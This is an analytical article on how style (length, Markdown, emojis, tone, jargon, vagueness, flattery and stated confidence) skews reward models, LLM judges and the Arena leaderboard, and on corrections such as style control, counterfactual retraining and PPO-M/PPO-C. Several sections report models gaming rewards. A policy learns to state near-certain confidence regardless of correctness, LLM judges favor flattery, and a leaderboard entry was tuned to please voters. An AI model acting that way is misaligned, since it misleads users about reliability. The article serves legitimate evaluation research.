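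Bold text has very little effect here. On its own, a difference of one standard deviation would move the win rate in an even match from 50% to 50.5%. Zhang and colleagues found much higher win rates for bold text, but they compared pairs that differed in nothing else.

### Which models moved

The table shows some of the changes in rank. Models that the votes cannot clearly separate share a rank.

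| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both | Hard prompts, before and after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

The two small models fell furthest, and the leader stayed first. LMSYS also says in its summary that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but in its table the model stays sixth after the full correction and gains one place on hard prompts.

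Controlling for Markdown alone moved GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Opus further in the rankings than controlling for length alone, even though length has the largest coefficient. A model's rank depends on both how much voters care about a style feature and how consistently the model differs from its rivals on it. The Markdown-only regression also counts some of the effect of length as an effect of lists.

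### Emojis, tone and the current leaderboard

Chatbot Arena had become LMArena by April 2025 and is now called Arena. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji count and five tone categories to the style features. Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned the tone categories, with instructions to consider only the chatbot's responses.

| Feature | With length and formatting | Emojis and tone only |
|---|---|---|
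| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |

Length still had the largest coefficient, at 0.238. Voters favored enthusiastic answers over neutral ones, while the number of emojis made almost no difference. This fits the weak human preference in the earlier Arena votes, but emojis could still matter to voters because emoji use and tone overlap. LMArena's sample of a "very positive" answer contains six emojis, and Gemini's tone labels may well have partly reflected emoji use. The emoji coefficient would then measure only the effect of additional emojis after controlling for tone. LMArena did not publish a fit that included emojis but not tone.

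According to the post, sentiment control would be added to all categories of the leaderboard "soon". Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which begins in July 2025, records no such addition through late October 2026. The dataset Arena released of its leaderboard history included text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control, but listed none with sentiment control.

Style control appears to be the default for ordinary chat, though the changelog doesn't announce this. On August 26, 2025, Arena switched the default for its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, without style control, after noticing that style had different effects in search. The switch would make little sense if the ordinary model had already been the default.

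Arena has also extended the method to biases unrelated to style. In May 2026 it began counting votes from direct chats it had converted into comparisons partway through. In these votes it found a bias toward the model on the left and an advantage for models from the same organization as the model that wrote the earlier turns. It added a term for each bias to the regression.

### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

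Meta's Llama 4 Maverick shows what can happen when a developer optimizes for these votes. Meta entered a version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental in the Arena, where it ranked second behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users then noticed that the public version did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen in the Arena.

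In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, said it would add the public version and changed its policy. Meta had partly disclosed the difference. According to the trade site Techedt, Meta's announcement called the entry an "experimental chat version", and its website described a model optimized for "conversationality".

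The experimental version of Maverick dropped in rank when LMArena controlled for style, emojis and tone. Without style control, it came ninth in the example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which used votes released in July 2025. The public version ranked much lower, at 260th of 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard on November 22, 2026. That put it below Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that was already in the 2024 rankings. The two versions' answers may also have differed in content, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of style. If the near-zero emoji coefficient is right, the emojis themselves won few votes and may only have accompanied the enthusiasm and length that voters rewarded.

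Developers can also exploit voters' tastes without training on them. Arena's *FAQ* says that AI companies test many variations of a model before release to find the best one. Choosing the variant with the most votes is a form of best-of-N in which human voters replace the reward model, so it favors whatever style voters like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticized such private testing. Arena replied that any provider may submit as many variants as its capacity allows, and that larger labs submit more because they develop more models. Under the April 2026 policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena removes a model tested before release from the leaderboard if the public version differs. That rule would apply to a repeat of the Maverick episode, but not to a developer who releases the same crowd-pleasing variant to the public.

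### What the correction removes besides style

LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational and that length may correlate with quality. It gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes the answer both longer and better. The regression can count that improvement as an effect of length. If 0.1 of the 0.249 length coefficient came from explanations that readers needed, model A's real advantage in the worked comparison would be about 0.18 rather than 0.08, and its corrected win rate should be 55% rather than 52%.

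Giving each model its own strength coefficient reduces this error. A model that always writes long, good answers doesn't by itself raise the length coefficient. That coefficient mainly reflects how votes between the same models change as the difference in their answer lengths varies across questions. It is still biased if a model's answers are both longer and better on some questions than on others.

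Refusals are a likely source of this problem. They are short, and users who wanted an answer tend to vote against them, so refusals make length look more valuable than it is. The correction then counts part of the penalty for refusing as a penalty for brevity and removes it, which raises the score of the model that refused. LMSYS mentions words associated with refusals as a possible extra feature, but its four controls don't include them.

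LMSYS responded to the objection by planning randomized trials of length and Markdown, but the 2025 post on sentiment still described its analysis as observational. Trials could show whether formatting causes people to vote for an answer, but not whether it should count in the answer's favor. If a numbered list wins votes by making a recipe easier to follow, subtracting the list's effect removes credit that the answer earned. LMSYS acknowledges that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation.

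Tone is similarly difficult to adjust for. Very negative answers beat neutral ones in 54% of comparisons and beat mildly negative ones in 65%. Arena suggests that this reflects users who asked for harshness, for instance with "Roast me". A sarcastic reply follows that instruction but would be a fault in response to a question about tax. A single coefficient for tone averages over both cases. When Arena dropped style control as the default for search, it acknowledged that the right adjustment depends on what people are asking for.

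### RM-Bench: the same answers in three styles

Tests of reward models can avoid part of this problem by using answers whose quality is known in advance. Liu and colleagues' *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a reward model notices a subtle difference in content when the style of the answers changes. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), the benchmark has about 1,330 prompts on chat, code, math and safety. Each prompt comes with a good answer and a bad one, both written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown.

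Comparing every good version with every bad one gives nine pairs per prompt. Easy accuracy covers the three pairs where the good answer has the more elaborate style, and normal accuracy covers the three where the styles match. Hard accuracy covers the three where the bad answer has the more elaborate style, so a preference for elaborate style favors the wrong answer.

The three figures need to be read separately, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for correct content and a fixed bonus for each step from concise to detailed to Markdown.

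| Hypothetical reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for content, 0.4 per style step | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 point for content, 0.6 per style step | 100% | 100% | 67% | 89% |
| 1 point for content, 1.2 per style step | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Style only | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The model in the third row picks the better answer whenever the styles match but the worse one in every hard pair. Someone who saw only its 67% average could easily conclude that it is mediocre at judging content. The model in the first row gets a perfect score despite its bias toward Markdown.

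Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat chance when the worse response had the more appealing style. The implicit rewards of DPO policies did better than ordinary reward models. Scores on the benchmark correlated strongly with policy performance, which suggests that the failures matter outside the test.

Those results are for reward models from 2024. Newer ones may do better, although in 2026 Sun and colleagues still found a format bias to correct.

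Hard accuracy also combines a bias toward longer answers with a bias toward Markdown. Only one of its three comparisons, a good answer in detailed plain text against a bad one in detailed Markdown, changes the formatting while holding the level of detail roughly constant. In the other two, the bad answer is more detailed than the good one. A reward model that favors longer answers could therefore score low even if it has no bias toward Markdown.

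## Lists, flattery, jargon and vagueness compared with human judgment

RM-Bench uses an answer key, but many features of style have none. Technical vocabulary helps some readers and confuses others, and sometimes a person wants a broad overview. For such features, Bharadwaj and colleagues used human readers' judgments as the standard. Besides length, they studied structure (mostly lists), jargon, vagueness and what they call sycophancy, which in their data is largely flattery. They define a vague answer as one that makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

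### Why one rewrite is not enough

A program can delete the markup for bold text, but removing jargon from an explanation requires rewriting it. Researchers use a language model for this, and it tends to change other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) showed how badly this can mislead. It tested whether a reward model's score for a movie review depends on the review beginning with a vowel, which it shouldn't. The researchers first added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote the reviews, it also corrected the typos without being asked.

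The reward model FsfairX gave one of these misspelled reviews a score of −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite, which no longer began with a vowel, scored −5.6. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o revise that rewrite to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so comparing them isolates the effect of the vowel, which is zero here. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but that rewrite also corrected the spelling.

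In symbols, take an answer $y$ that lacks the feature. Let $\mathrm{Re}(\cdot,1)$ be a rewrite that adds it and $\mathrm{Re}(\cdot,0)$ a rewrite that removes it. The estimated effect for that answer is

$$\delta = r\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

The method assumes that the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect adds to the score rather than interacting with the feature. If both assumptions hold, the accidental changes contribute the same expected amount to both terms and drop out of the average. In the movie-review experiment, estimates from a single rewrite moved further from zero as typos became more frequent, while estimates from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

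Reber and colleagues also applied the method to OffsetBias, the corrected version of FsfairX. The correction seemed to reduce length bias less than a simple comparison of long and short answers had suggested, and it may have added a penalty for complexity.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used this protocol for all their pairs, with GPT-4o writing the original answers and both rewrites.

The assumptions are doubtful for vagueness. One instruction asks GPT-4o for a general overview that touches on many aspects, and the other asks for depth on the most relevant aspect at about the same length. In the paper's example, the vague version is a bulleted list and the specific version is prose. The effect of a list that appears in only one direction doesn't cancel out. Because these reward models strongly favor lists, lists could account for some of their apparent preference for vagueness.

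In the appendix, the instruction for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing flattery. This is probably a misprint, since people are unlikely to have preferred one version in about nine out of ten pairs if both had kept their lists.

Another limit is that the accidental changes cancel only on average. Reber and colleagues estimate the mean difference in score, whereas skew is how often the difference is positive. Suppose a feature adds 0.1 to every score, and accidental differences within pairs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The mean difference is still 0.1, but the skew is 54%, when it would be 100% without the accidental differences. This affects the comparison with people less, because the raters and the models read the same two texts, including any accidental changes.

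### Who judged what

The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. Those for structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For flattery, they generated questions that express an opinion. For vagueness, they took 78 questions about language-processing research from an existing dataset and generated 22 similar ones.

Three people rated each pair. For most features they were paid online workers in the United States and the United Kingdom, 300 per feature. Three of the paper's authors rated the vagueness pairs because these needed specialist knowledge. Raters could declare a tie, and pairs without a clear majority were dropped, leaving 85 to 98 pairs per feature.

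The four reward models have between 2 and 27 billion parameters. All were trained on the same Skywork collection of 80,000 comparisons, so a quirk in that collection could show up in all four. The three LLM judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The two measures, skew and the miscalibration rate, are easier to interpret after splitting the disagreements by direction. Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with the feature and people prefer the other version. Let $b$ be the share in which people prefer the feature and the model does not. Then

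$$\text{Skew}_{\text{model}} - \text{Skew}_{\text{human}} = a - b, \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = a + b$$

Equal skews therefore mean only that $a$ and $b$ are equal.

### Four features, four patterns

The table gives averages over the four reward models before any correction.

| Feature | Pairs with a majority | Reward models prefer it | People prefer it | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 95 | 89.5% | about as often | 12.6% |
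| Jargon | 91 | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
| Vagueness | 98 | about 61% | much less often | over 50% |
| Flattery | 85 | slightly less often than people | about 50% | 40.6% |

(For structure, the paper gives a miscalibration rate of about 15% in one place and 12.6% in another.)

The reward models' skew on lists was extreme but matched people's own taste. Their skew on jargon, 47.5%, would pass the neutrality test, yet people rejected the jargon in about four pairs out of five.

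Whether people preferred the jargon made almost no difference to the reward models' scores. If the miscalibration rate was exactly 50%, the equations give $a$ as about 38% and $b$ as about 12%, which means the models chose jargon in 48% of the pairs where people preferred plain wording and in 44% of the pairs where people preferred jargon.

Reward models tend to prefer vague answers, while people tend to prefer specific ones. In the paper's example, someone asks how researchers have studied the generation of clarification questions. People preferred an answer with technical detail about particular kinds of model, while the preference model chose a list of broad headings such as "Diverse Applications". The human evidence is weaker here than for the other features because the raters were among the paper's authors, who describe a preference for vague answers to scientific questions as a clear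 flaw. They are also specialists, and a newcomer to the field might well prefer the overview.

The LLM judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people, while the reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. Replacing one of these reward models with one of these judges would therefore introduce a bias toward flattery. The judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

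The flattery pairs mostly test tone. GPT-4o was instructed to make the answer more agreeable, for instance by validating the user's perspective and mirroring the user's language, without going "over the top". Where the user's opinion is a matter of taste, agreeing with it also can't be a factual error. The results therefore provide little evidence about agreement with a mistaken user.

People's 50% on flattery may reflect near-random votes rather than a judgment that flattery was useful half the time. The paper's agreement rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so three raters tossing coins would average 75%. The raters reached 74.1% on flattery, compared with 80.7% on structure and 85.7% on vagueness. If the majority vote on a flattery pair is close to a coin toss, even a very good reward model would disagree with it on nearly half the pairs, so much of the 40.6%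 miscalibration may be noise in the human votes.

### What the training data can explain

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork data. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. If a list were the only difference between two answers, a 65.5% share would lead a Bradley-Terry reward model to score the answer with the list about 0.64 higher, which is enough to decide most pairs that differ in little else.

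That accounts reasonably well for structure. Jargon is harder to explain, because the training labels slightly favor it while the raters clearly did not. The paper suggests that jargon usually appears alongside other features, and that people notice it more when a rewrite isolates it. For example, an expert's answer may use technical terms and also be right, but a rewrite adds the terms without the expertise.

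The training labels don't obviously explain why reward models score vague answers higher when people reject them, because vagueness correlates with the chosen answers in the training data about as strongly as with the raters' choices. The models may have learned to reward something that often accompanies vagueness, such as lists or breadth of coverage, but the paper doesn't test this.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also computed how strongly the difference in a feature between two answers correlates with which answer wins. Averaged over the five features, the correlation is +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. The model's correlation is three times as large and has the opposite sign, which means that on average the model tends to prefer the answer with more of a feature, while people tend to prefer the one with less.

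On average, the reward model favors these features (a correlation of +0.36), while people mildly dislike them (−0.12). Shrinking the features' effect on the score to zero would therefore still leave a gap. If the human correlation were +0.12, the reward model would be exaggerating a taste people have, and shrinking the effect would bring the two into line. The human average also combines different preferences. People liked lists and disliked jargon, and these partly cancel in a mean, so −0.12 is compatible with strong preferences in both directions.

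### Training against the feature

The correction is the counterfactual training described earlier, in which a language model adds the feature to a rejected answer and the reward model learns to prefer the chosen one. The researchers needed comparisons where neither answer had the feature. They used GPT-4o to label structure, jargon and vagueness, and detected flattery by searching for stock phrases such as "Great question!". They fine-tuned each reward model on 500 to 1,000 new pairs. For structure and jargon, they added 250 ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the data from being too one-sided.

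In the main text, the miscalibration rate falls by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. It rises from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The table uses the appendix's figures, which differ slightly because of rounding. Its last two columns follow from the equations above because the human votes stayed the same while the scores changed. All changes are in percentage points.

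| Feature | Skew | Miscalibration (95% interval) | Model favors feature, people don't | People favor feature, model doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) | −26.3 | +3.6 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) | −21.4 | +4.4 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) | −9.3 | +5.9 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) | −2.7 | +7.4 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) | −2.1 | +5.9 |

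Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the results for structure and flattery as overcorrection because reducing both preferences moved the reward models away from the human rate. Before the correction, the models chose lists as often as people did and flattery slightly less often.

The last column suggests that each correction created new disagreements, adding roughly 4 to 7 points, in which people preferred the response with the feature and the corrected reward model preferred the one without it. For jargon and vagueness, the correction removed many more disagreements of the opposite kind, so the total still fell sharply. For structure and flattery, it removed only 2 to 3 points of them, although the reward models had favored flattery against people's choice in nearly 20% of pairs.

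The correction goes past the human rate because every new pair penalizes the feature, and the loss keeps falling as the penalty grows. Ordinary comparisons could partly offset this, but the 250 added for structure did not prevent the drop.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) broadens this kind of training. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to rewrite text, degrading qualities that should count while changing as little else as possible. This is meant to make the reward model sensitive to those qualities as well as indifferent to spurious ones. These rewrites are also imperfect, and the paper calls ideal counterfactual texts intractable.

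### Matching how often, but not when

Judged by overall preference rates, the correction appears to have worked best on jargon. Afterward, the reward models preferred the jargon version in about 22% of pairs, close to the human rate of 20.9%. The miscalibration rate fell by 17 points but had started above 50%, so the models still disagreed with people on at least a third of the pairs. Choosing the jargon version at random in 22% of pairs would produce about as much disagreement, so there is no sign that the models learned in which pairs people prefer jargon.

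There may have been little to learn from the raters' judgments of jargon. They agreed 77.3% of the time, only slightly more than expected by chance, so they shared a general dislike of jargon but didn't agree much on the exceptions.

The example also shows that the miscalibration rate can fall even when a reward model is overcorrected. A model that never preferred jargon would disagree with people on only 20.9% of pairs, a lower rate than the corrected models achieved, but it would also penalize technical terms in an answer to a specialist who needs them. When people usually dislike a feature, a blanket penalty yields a low miscalibration rate, and the overcorrection is visible only when the skews are compared.

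Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o wrote the jargon in both the training pairs and the test pairs, following the same instructions. The corrected models may have learned to recognize GPT-4o's version of jargon and might miss the kind that another model or a human expert would write. They could also have learned to mark down any answer that GPT-4o had rewritten, because only the rejected answers in the training pairs were rewrites. That cannot explain the lower skew, however, because both versions of every test pair are rewrites.

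Correcting one feature at a time barely changed general accuracy, as measured by average RewardBench scores. Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 new pairs for each, but left out structure and flattery. In this combined run, skew fell to just over 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness, miscalibration fell by 15.1 and 17.9 points respectively, and RewardBench scores dropped by about 0.9% on average. The researchers describe RewardBench as a coarse measure of usefulness, and they did not train a policy on the corrected scores.

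### How far 100 pairs go

With 85 to 98 usable pairs, only large effects can be distinguished from chance. The gap between the LLM judges and people on flattery is large enough, and so are the drops in miscalibration for jargon and vagueness, whose intervals exclude zero. However, the true drop for jargon could be anywhere from 3 to 31 points.

The rises for structure and flattery could both be due to chance. By the paper's method, a rise of 4.7 points would need about 440 pairs to be distinguishable from chance, and a rise of 3.8 points about 1,300. That method treats the scores before and after correction as separate samples, although they come from the same pairs. A paired test could be more sensitive, but the paper doesn't report one. Overcorrection is a plausible explanation, given how the training pairs work, but the measurements do not establish it.

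The experiment does not show whether the correction works on models that favor flattery more than people do. The reward models that received the correction did not have this bias. The LLM judges did, but Bharadwaj and colleagues used them only as evaluators and did not try to correct them.

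## Confident tone: rewarding certainty whether or not the answer is right

Human ratings are an unreliable standard for judging confident answers, because confident wording affects how well raters spot mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either assertively or cautiously and hid the instruction from the raters. Paid online workers marked factual errors in 2.2% of the assertive answers and 7.1% of the cautious ones. The researchers checked a sample of roughly 50 answers of each kind themselves and found errors in 24.6% of the assertive answers and 12.5% of the cautious ones. Ratings of overall quality also rose with ratings of assertiveness (correlation 0.68), although this may be because good answers sound more assertive.

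Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that raters in four public preference datasets disliked hedging but did not favor certainty. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, and slightly preferred plain texts to emphatic ones. A reward model trained on these datasets was given only opening words, such as "I think it's", and scored plain ones 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. These scores therefore could not depend on whether an answer was right.

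### The same answer with a 2 or a 9

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor confidence regardless of answer quality. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, added a prompt asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, and appended a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. The scores were random whole numbers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence.

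In the main comparison, the two texts were identical except for the confidence score. ArmoRM and the DPO policy Tulu-2-DPO-7B both preferred the high-confidence version, whether the answer was the better or the worse one of its RewardBench pair. Leng and colleagues call the preference consistent and show the counts in bar charts, but don't state a rate. Every other reward model they tested had the same bias to some degree. The bias was weaker without the prompt that explains the scale.

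They also gave the better answer a low confidence score and the worse answer a high one. The worse answer then won far more often than it did without the scores, so stated confidence can outweigh a real difference in content.

The test never compares an answer that has a confidence score with a copy that has none, so it can't show whether reward models reward a 9 or penalize a 2. RewardBench also labels answers as better or worse rather than right or wrong. One of the "worse" answers in the paper explains how to detail a car and contains no obvious mistake, so it's not clear that it deserves low confidence.

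### Why the score should not ignore confidence

Readers use an answer's tone to judge how far to trust it, so confidence makes a right answer more useful and a wrong one more harmful. Confidence should therefore raise the score when the answer is right and lower it when the answer is wrong, whereas a correction for bold text can aim for zero effect on the score.

A reward model that ignored confidence would pass a neutrality test, but a policy trained on it would earn no extra reward for warning readers that an answer is doubtful. The two-head method used for bold text could at best produce such a model, since it pushes the overall correlation toward zero. Fein and colleagues' ordering test is therefore the right check on their removal of a hedging direction.

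A regression with one coefficient for confidence has the same problem. It needs a term for confidence multiplied by correctness, and no program can count correctness the way it counts bold words. Leng and colleagues substitute preference labels for correctness in one correction and the reward model's own score in the other.

### Training the reward model in both directions

The first correction, PPO-M, fine-tunes an existing reward model before reinforcement learning begins. Each comparison supplies four texts: the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$, each with a high confidence score $h$ and a low one $l$. The loss is

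$$L = -\log \sigma\big(R(y_c,h) - R(y_c,l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(R(y_r,l) - R(y_r,h)\big)$$

The first term rewards high confidence on the chosen answer, and the second rewards low confidence on the rejected one.

Suppose the reward model adds the same bonus $b$ for high confidence to every answer. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(b) - \log\sigma(-b)$, which has a minimum of 1.39 at $b = 0$. A uniform bonus or penalty of 1 raises it to 1.63. But if the model adds 1 for confidence on chosen answers and subtracts 1 on rejected ones, the loss falls to 0.63. The model can therefore get below 1.39 only by making the effect of confidence depend on the answer. These training pairs favor high and low confidence equally, unlike those of Bharadwaj and colleagues.

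The training data came from twelve public datasets, with about 2,500 comparisons from each. Where the datasets included quality scores, Leng and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed widely. In some math pairs, for instance, both answers reach the same solution by different routes, so training the model to prefer low confidence on one of them would mislead it. Four datasets had no scores, so the researchers drew pairs from them at random.

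The corrected reward models preferred low confidence on rejected answers, as intended. But their preference for high confidence on chosen answers, which was worth keeping, also weakened.

### Comparing the reward with a running average

The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training. When the policy gives an answer with a confidence score, the method removes the confidence line and scores the rest, which gives $\hat r$. It compares this with $\Delta r$, a running average that moves a tenth of the way toward each new batch's mean score. The final reward is

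$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \Delta r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and $w$ is 2. Suppose the running average is 1.

| Score of the answer alone | Stated confidence | Adjustment | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 out of 10 | 2 × 1 × 0.4 = +0.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2 out of 10 | 2 × 1 × (−0.3) = −0.6 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 9 out of 10 | 2 × (−1) × 0.4 = −0.8 | −0.8 |
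| 0 | 2 out of 10 | 2 × (−1) × (−0.3) = +0.6 | 0.6 |

High confidence raises the reward for an answer that scores above the running average and lowers it for one that scores below. If the running average is 1 and the next batch averages 2, the running average rises to 1.1.

The average has to be updated as the policy trains. When Leng and colleagues fixed it at its initial value, the policy remained about as overconfident as without a correction. This is probably because scores rise during training, so nearly every answer soon scores above the fixed average and expressing confidence is almost always rewarded.

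At $w = 2$, the formula gives an answer with a stated confidence of zero exactly the average reward, whatever its quality. A policy can therefore avoid a low reward for a bad answer by stating zero confidence, and it gains nothing from improving that answer unless it also states more confidence. This may contribute to a trade-off that Leng and colleagues found, in which raising $w$ from 0.5 to 2 improved the confidence scores but lowered performance on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 14.7 to 13.7.

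The other weakness is that $\Delta r$ is an average over different questions. Bradley-Terry training does not determine how high the scores for one question should be relative to those for another. A right answer can score below the average just because answers to that question tend to score low, and the formula then rewards the policy for expressing low confidence in it.

### Calibration and accuracy after training

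Leng and colleagues trained policies from Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. Of the single-turn prompts, 25% asked for a confidence score. The main measure was expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

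If a model always gives its confidence as 9 out of 10 and is right 70% of the time, its calibration error is 20 points. This measure is unrelated to the miscalibration rate, despite the similar name.

The table gives results for Llama3-8B when it had to answer without showing its working. Each cell lists calibration error, then accuracy, both in percent. The "uncorrected" run used the same confidence prompts as PPO-M but kept the original reward model.

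| Test | Before RLHF | Standard PPO | Uncorrected, with confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.1 / 12.2 | 88.4 / 11.0 | 89.5 / 10.5 | 83.9 / 11.9 | 80.3 / 10.5 |
| SciQ | 9.3 / 87.3 | 6.8 / 91.1 | 9.6 / 90.4 | 2.7 / 89.8 | 3.2 / 90.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 / 71.8 | 17.3 / 76.4 | 22.2 / 77.5 | 12.1 / 77.1 | 4.6 / 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 / 41.1 | 42.5 / 46.5 | 54.8 / 44.1 | 39.9 / 47.0 | 34.9 / 44.6 |
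| Object counting | 50.5 / 48.3 | 50.8 / 49.1 | 49.7 / 50.3 | 47.9 / 50.5 | 44.1 / 50.9 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 / 48.0 | 40.8 / 50.5 | 49.5 / 50.1 | 38.5 / 50.2 | 33.2 / 48.0 |

Both corrections reduced calibration error on all six tests, but the remaining error was often large. Accuracy stayed within about 2.5 points of standard PPO. When Llama3 could work through the GSM8K problems step by step, PPO-M reduced calibration error by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points.

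The effect of the reward model's bias is clearest in the uncorrected run, where the policy learned to state a confidence of 10 out of 10 almost every time. If a policy is overconfident at every level, its calibration error is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so the accuracy and calibration error in each cell add up to its average confidence. In this run, the sum is about 99% or more on every test.

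Standard PPO had a milder effect. In this table, calibration error fell on four of the six tests because accuracy rose more than confidence did, although Leng and colleagues write that standard PPO worsens calibration. Its training prompts never asked for a confidence score, so the bias toward high scores had little opportunity to affect training.

### Lower confidence or better-placed confidence

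Calibration error can fall even when the policy can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, as with Mistral-7B on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. PPO-M reduced the error from 11.2% in the uncorrected run to 1.1%, with 88.8% of answers correct. A policy with the same accuracy that stated a confidence of 9 out of 10 for every answer would have had an error of 1.2%.

Another measure, AUC, helps separate the two cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that stated confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. PPO-M scored 0.51 in the Mistral example. When Llama3 answered without showing its working, AUC after either correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.61, and on TruthfulQA, PPO-C lowered it from 0.54 to 0.49 while also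 lowering the calibration error. Much of the improvement in these runs therefore came from a general reduction in confidence. Leng and colleagues found that the Llama3 policy's most common confidence score on TruthfulQA fell from 10 to 9.

A version for DPO was better at matching confidence to correctness. It adds the two confidence terms to the ordinary DPO loss and trains the policy without a separate reward model. The table shows results for Mistral-7B on GSM8K with step-by-step working.

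| Training | Calibration error | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing DPO policy | 41.8% | 0.53 | 57.2% |
| Further DPO on the calibration pairs, without confidence terms | 34.6% | 0.60 | 59.9% |
| Further DPO with confidence terms | 18.9% | 0.72 | 61.6% |

The extra data accounts for part of the gain, but the confidence terms clearly contributed too. An AUC of 0.72 means the policy often assigned higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

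The PPO corrections were also fragile. When Leng and colleagues trained the reward model on both its ordinary ranking loss and the confidence loss, the policy's calibration error on CommonsenseQA was 22.9%, slightly higher than with no correction. Using both PPO-M and PPO-C gave an error of 17.7%, higher than either gave alone.

All of these results concern prompted numerical confidence scores. Leng and colleagues did not test whether their corrections change the tone of ordinary answers, which can include phrases such as "It's definitely" or "I'm not sure".

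### When the reward model can't tell right from wrong

PPO-C treats answers with above-average scores as correct. In the worked example, if the reward model gives a persuasive wrong answer a score of 2, the policy receives a reward of 2.8 for stating a confidence of 9 out of 10 and only 1.4 for stating 2. The correction then rewards overconfidence in wrong answers, which it was meant to prevent.

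Suppose the reward model scores right answers above the average and wrong ones below it with probability $q$, and does the reverse otherwise, always by the same margin. The average incentive to state the appropriate confidence is then proportional to $2q - 1$. It is strongest when $q$ is 1, falls to 20% of that when $q$ is 0.6, and vanishes at 0.5. Below 0.5, the policy learns to be more confident when it is wrong. Reward models did so poorly on RM-Bench's hard pairs that $q$ could easily be below 0.5 on some questions.

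PPO-C can also magnify other biases in the score. With $w = 2$, it multiplies any difference in $\hat r$ by twice the stated confidence. A bonus of 0.4 for bold text becomes 0.72 when the stated confidence is 9 out of 10.

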